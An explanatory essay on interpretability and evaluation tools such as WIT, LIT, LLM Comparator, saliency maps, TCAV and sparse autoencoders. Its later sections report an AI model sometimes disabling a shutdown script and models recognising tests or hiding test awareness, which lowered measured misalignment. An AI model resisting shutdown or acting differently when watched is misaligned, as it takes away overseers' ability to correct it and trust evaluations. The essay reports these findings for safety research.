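Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model many times on changed inputs. WIT does roughly this, on a much smaller scale, when a user edits a record or draws a partial dependence plot. In the researchers' example, checking whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features takes about 20,000 runs to reach a true positive rate of over 90%. WIT's default plot uses ten runs for one feature.

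### Checking a map by editing the sentence

The edits to LIT's example review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", confirmed that "not" mattered and also showed that its effect depended on another word. "Not" made the sentence with "ultimate" negative, but the model classified the version with "worst" as positive even though it kept "not". A map with one score per word cannot show that dependence.

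The edits don't establish that the map ranked the words correctly. Tenney and colleagues report no edits to words with low scores, such as "gangster", and deleting one of those might also have changed the prediction. Swapping "ultimate" for "worst" removes one strong word and adds another, so the change in prediction could come from either. Two edits to one review can't show that the model handles negation in general. A better check would be to delete each word in turn, compare the changes in prediction with the map, and repeat this for all 56 reviews that contain "not".

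### Edited records that could not exist

Editing one feature can also mislead users when that feature is correlated with another. The UCI Census dataset records education twice, as a level such as "HS-grad" or "Doctorate" and as a number from 1 to 16. If a model uses both, WIT's partial dependence plot for the level would change a high-school graduate into a person with a doctorate but leave the number at 9. No such person is in the data, so the model has had no chance to learn a sensible prediction. If the model relies mainly on the number, the plot will be nearly flat, and a user could wrongly conclude that education hardly matters. The researcher who found a bug through a flat plot was therefore right to check the code.

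Wexler and colleagues knew about correlated features. They contrast WIT with Prospector, an earlier tool that relies on features being independent, and say WIT users can analyse several related features together. Slicing the data allows this, but changing one feature at a time to draw a plot still produces unlikely records. WIT's global plots also average the results over all the data, which can hide opposing effects. If longer hours raise the score for half of the people and lower it equally for the rest, the plot shows a flat line.

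LIME has a similar weakness, because it relies on sentences with words removed at random, which are unlike normal text. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME's accuracy depended on how they filled the gaps. Nearest counterfactuals avoid this problem because they are real records, but they usually differ from the original in several ways at once.

The hardest cases involve sex and race. The WIT paper suggests asking whether a woman would have got a loan "if she were male instead of female". Changing her recorded sex in WIT leaves her job, hours and income the same, although a man with a similar background might have had a different job or higher pay. The edit therefore tests whether the model uses the recorded sex directly. If sex was never an input, the edit will change nothing, even if the model gives women worse results because of their occupations. Changing the recorded race in the police-stop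 model would likewise leave the place and the criminal record unchanged.

This is why the WIT paper's warning about the word "counterfactual" matters. In the causal sense used by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a counterfactual changes one thing and lets the consequences follow, which requires a theory of what causes what. WIT has no such theory. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) offers principles for spelling out the assumptions and choices that people often leave unstated when they use counterfactuals. For the loan question, a user would have to decide which of the woman's other features should change along with her sex, since WIT has no setting that determines this.

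LIT's pronoun test is more reliable. Swapping "he" for "she" in a sentence about a technician creates another normal sentence with the same correct answer, so any change in the model's answer comes from a flaw in the model.

### How people read explanations

Even an accurate explanation can mislead someone who reads too much into it. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied how data scientists use two other tools, the SHAP package and InterpretML's generalised additive models, which are simple enough to plot one feature at a time. The researchers interviewed six people about common problems in their work, watched 11 use the tools and surveyed 197. The data scientists tended to over-trust the tools, according to a student's summary of the study under the same title (Jude, 2020).

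In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues gave interpretability tools to some of 119 machine-learning practitioners (*Interpretability Gone Bad*, 2024). Those with the tools spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance result. They explain the difference by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

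WIT and LIT might reduce this problem, because both let users test an explanation within seconds by changing the input. But the people in the experiment who had tools used them to finish sooner, and a LIT user in a hurry could just as easily accept the first map without testing it.

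## What happened when models outgrew inspection by hand?

A person can edit a record in seconds, but can only edit so many. WIT could also load only about 100,000 records, the limit Huber complained about, because it kept all its data in the browser's memory. That design let people examine sensitive records without sending them to a server. Wexler and colleagues estimated in 2019 that an ordinary laptop could load about 100,000 rows with 10 to 100 columns, but only about 2,000 images of 78 by 64 pixels.

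LIT's interface could handle about 10,000 examples in 2020. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged that it scaled less well than offline tools such as TensorFlow Model Analysis, which provides only overall metrics. Version 0.5, which Wang (2022) announced in *[LIT v0.5 Release] Learning Interpretability Tool*, worked better with large datasets, up to about 100,000 examples, which is far more than a person can inspect by hand.

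### More slices than anyone can read

A dataset with ten features, each with five possible values, has 45 pairs of features. Each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so slicing the data by two features gives 1,125 slices.

| Features combined | Ways to choose them | Slices | Average records per slice, out of 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 45 | 1,125 | 4,000 |
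| 3 | 120 | 15,000 | 800 |

Reading the two-feature slices at half a minute each would take more than nine hours, and the three-feature slices would take 125 hours. WIT makes this faster by listing all 25 slices for a pair of features in one table, which it can sort by accuracy. But its performance view combines at most two features. If a model fails only for older women in one occupation, its better results for the other people in each two-feature slice may hide the problem.

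Some of WIT's users requested an automatic search for weak slices, which would save reading but produce false positives. Suppose a model performs equally well for everyone, and a program flags any slice that does worse at the usual 5% significance level. It would flag about 56 of the 1,125 two-feature slices by chance, and about 750 of the 15,000 three-feature ones. The user would need fresh data to tell which gaps were real, and would still have to decide which of those mattered.

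### When there is no single right answer

Slicing works when each of the model's answers is either right or wrong. A language model that drafts an email can produce many different good answers, so there are no false positives to count and no threshold to adjust. A developer can ask people to compare its answers with another model's, but this is expensive with thousands of prompts and dozens of models to test.

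Teams at Google therefore often had another language model do the rating, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. They then read the results in spreadsheets, which make long texts hard to compare. *LLM Comparator* (2024), by Kahng, Tenney and eight colleagues, including Wexler, describes a tool they built for exploring these ratings.

An evaluation works as follows:

1. A developer chooses a new model (A), a baseline model (B) and a set of prompts, usually a few hundred to a few thousand.
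2. Both models answer every prompt.
3. The judge model reads a prompt and the two answers, explains which is better and gives a rating on a seven-point scale. Software converts the rating to a number, such as 1.5 for "A is much better", 0.5 for "A is slightly better" and −1.5 for "B is much better".
4. The judge repeats this several times, with the order of the answers swapped in half of the runs.
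5. The software averages the ratings for each prompt. In a typical setting, A wins if the average is above 0.25, B wins if it is below −0.25, and anything in between is a tie.
6. The software combines the results for all the prompts into an average score and a win rate.

Swapping the order of the answers helps because a judge may favour an answer for its position. In an invented example, the judge gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 when A comes first, and 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 when B comes first. The first three ratings average 0.83, but all six average 0.33, so A's win is much narrower than the first order suggests. If p is the judge's real preference and b is a fixed bonus for coming first, the two orders give p + b and p − b, which average to p. Swapping can't remove a bias towards long answers, because an answer's length is the same in either position.

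Kahng and colleagues describe a user who wants to know why a new model has a win rate of 54%. With 300 prompts and no ties, the 95% margin of error is nearly 6 percentage points, so the models might be equally good. Distinguishing 54% from 50% would take about 600 prompts. LLM Comparator displays these margins for each category of prompt, such as coding or poetry, where they are wider because the samples are smaller.

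### Why did the judge prefer one answer?

The tool also groups the judge's reasons. A language model condenses the reasons for each prompt into bullet points, using only the ratings on the majority side. It then suggests three to five labels, such as "is more concise", based on a sample of 200 bullets. The software computes embeddings for the bullets and labels and matches each bullet to the labels whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold, so a bullet can match several labels or none. The model then proposes new labels for the unmatched bullets, and the process repeats until there are ten labels. For each label, the screen shows how often the judge gave that reason for preferring A and for preferring B.

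A model wrote these reasons, so they need checking too. The judge writes its reason before its rating, so the reason can influence the rating, but nothing guarantees that it did. Leaving out the minority's reasons also hides disagreement. If four of six ratings favour A, the user sees a summary of only those four unless they open the individual ratings.

Users can check some of the judge's reasons by counting. If the judge often calls model A's answers "more organized", a user can write a short search pattern for bulleted lists and compare how often each model uses them. The tool also finds phrases that one model uses much more often than the other. In Kahng and colleagues' example data, "Here's an example" appeared 60 times in one model's answers and five times in the other's.

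Counting cannot establish whether an answer is true. One of the paper's usage scenarios, with confidential details changed, involves a model trained on newer data. The judge rates its answers about the news higher because they seem more up to date, while the older model's answers are often apologies for not having the information. The engineer worries that the new model's answers are made up and consults a colleague who specialises in that problem.

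### What people still read

More than 1,000 people at Google used LLM Comparator to analyse over 2,500 evaluations in its first five months. This is much better evidence of use than exists for WIT or LIT. But Google's evaluation software gave people a link to the tool when a run finished, and many may just have clicked it. Over 280 users analysed at least three evaluations, which suggests that most tried only one or two. About 100 opened ten or more.

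Kahng and colleagues watched six people use the tool on their own evaluations. One hid the judge's scores and tried to predict them from the answers. Another read the examples where the new model had lost, partly to check whether the judge was right. A third noticed a category with an unusually high win rate, counted the words in each answer, and found several irrelevant answers of only one or two words, which the win rate alone would not have revealed.

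In a survey of 26 repeat users, 18 said they often or always spent time reading individual prompts and answers. Of the 24 who answered a question about telling two models apart with confidence, 20 found the tool helpful. People who disliked the tool were less likely to become repeat users, so the survey probably overstates how helpful it is. The results still suggest that people needed to read individual answers, even though automatic ratings had changed which ones they read.

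The public version was not active for long. PAIR's GitHub page still listed it as an ordinary repository in December 2025, but PAIR had archived it by August 2026, making the code read-only. The archiving doesn't show whether teams inside Google still use their own version.

### Saliency maps for long prompts

LIT's developers also adapted saliency maps to large language models. A prompt can contain hundreds or thousands of word pieces, and a separate score for each is hard to read. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024), which Wexler did not co-author, describes a new LIT feature that combines the scores.

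The user selects part of the model's answer, such as a sentence. LIT calculates a gradient-based score for every earlier word piece, then adds up the scores within each word, sentence or paragraph and shades the text accordingly. It offers Grad-L2 and gradient-times-input because they take little compute to run on large models.

Adding the scores favours long passages. A sentence with 30 pieces that score 0.02 each totals 0.6, while a phrase with three pieces that score 0.1 each totals only 0.3, although each of its pieces scores five times as high. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long passages may look too important, but didn't find this a major problem in the cases they tried.

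In one case, a developer asks Gemma, a Google language model, whether a diner will like a dish, and includes three worked examples in the prompt. For a diner who can't eat eggs, the model describes quiche as containing eggs but still recommends trying it. The map highlights a line in one of the examples about onion soup containing onions, which that example's diner dislikes. The next line of the example, "You have to try it," is a mistake. The developer corrects the line and runs the model again.

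The developer used the map to find the right area, but found the error by reading. Proofreading three short examples might have been as quick. A map would be more useful with a long prompt, which takes much longer to proofread.

In a second, less encouraging case, the model gets a maths problem wrong, and the saliency map spreads its scores evenly over the earlier answers. After the developer removes some calculation notes from the prompt, the map concentrates on the relevant numbers, but the model still gets the sum wrong. Tenney and colleagues write that most saliency methods "do not causally predict model behavior", and recommend using them to decide what to edit next.

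### Automating the questions too

LLM Comparator and Sequence Salience both need someone to supply the prompts. Newer tools automate more of the evaluation. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a model a set of tasks, lets it use tools such as a command line, and scores the results with a fixed rule or a judge model. People still write the tests, choosing the tasks and deciding what counts as success.

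Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, also automates much of the conversation. A researcher describes a situation to investigate, such as an AI agent that discovers fraud at work. One model simulates the users and tools in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. The researcher still has to read the worrying transcripts, since the judge can be wrong and the model under test may have detected that the situation was fake. Whereas WIT's users chose and edited records themselves, Petri's users can leave most of the probing to a model and spend their time on suspicious results.

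### From concepts to sparse autoencoders

Other researchers wanted to know what happens inside the model between prompt and answer. Wexler had contributed to this work too, as one of Been Kim's co-authors on TCAV, the concept test used in the dog-breed study.

To test whether an image model uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures with stripes and random pictures without them. The researcher runs them through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers that one of its layers produces. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups, and this gives a direction v in the space of activations that stands for "more striped". For a zebra picture with activations a, let h(a) be the score for "zebra" that the rest of the network calculates from them. Its sensitivity to stripes is

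S = ∇h(a) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. The researcher repeats the test with random pictures in place of the striped ones to check that the score isn't due to chance. Google PAIR lists TCAV among LIT's built-in functions.

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are supposed to find concepts without being told what to look for. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. In a common version, the SAE turns the activations a into a long list z, consisting mostly of zeros, and uses z to build a copy â. Training minimises

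‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ gives a shorter description but usually a worse copy. Researchers then look at the texts or images that activate each feature and try to work out what it represents.

Researchers usually train SAEs because single neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts. A famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that early model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that the same holds for language models. If so, researchers could study the neurons directly.

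### Doubts about a full explanation

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. Earlier that month, members of its interpretability team had explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) why they were giving SAE research a lower priority. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had measured progress by how well an SAE copied activations with few features. They now thought this was a mistake, because nobody knew how good a copy had to be before it was useful.

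The team learned more from tests on practical tasks. They had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. SAEs were better for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, or signs that a model represents whether it knows about a person or place. The team concluded that SAEs were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

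Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to try simple methods first. They investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the instructions to finish the problems and also allow the shutdown had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Changing the prompt to see how the model responds is much the same procedure as editing a record in WIT.

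Some cases needed access to the model's internals. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on its existing tests, partly because the model had become better at recognising them as tests. When researchers identified a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the simpler method.

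A commenter on the post objected that scientists like Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be used, so choosing projects by their expected usefulness may steer researchers away from deep insights. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and say their own team disagrees about the balance. They still think too many researchers choose projects out of curiosity.

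Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may miss more problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at reasoning this way than its earlier models. Unwritten reasoning also weakens the method that worked on Gemini, because the researchers got their hypothesis from Gemini's written reasoning.

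One newer approach translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means the description contains more information about the activation. Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

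The sentences are easier to read than a saliency map but could be just as misleading, because training rewards an accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward a faithful description. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods, including changing the prompt.

### Did the older tools' limits cause the change?

For text evaluation, LLM Comparator is connected fairly directly to LIT. Wexler, Tenney and Pushkarna worked on both, and LLM Comparator kept the idea of moving between overall results, slices and single examples. But Kahng and colleagues attribute the need for the new tool to how hard free text is to judge and how awkward spreadsheets are, not to any failure of WIT or LIT.

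There is less reason to think that the limits of WIT and LIT drove researchers to study internals. Tools for visualising networks' internals were already common when WIT appeared, and TCAV dates from the same year. Wexler and colleagues did see value in looking inside models, and suggested in 2019 that WIT could use gradients and TCAV when a model's internals were available. Nanda and colleagues attribute their later change of direction to rapid AI progress and the mixed record of interpretability research. Lindsey's reasons are also about newer models and present-day safety work.

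The two approaches share some people and software. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the WIT and TCAV papers, also contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, includes a module that loads its models into LIT, according to the library's *transformer_lens.lit package* page.
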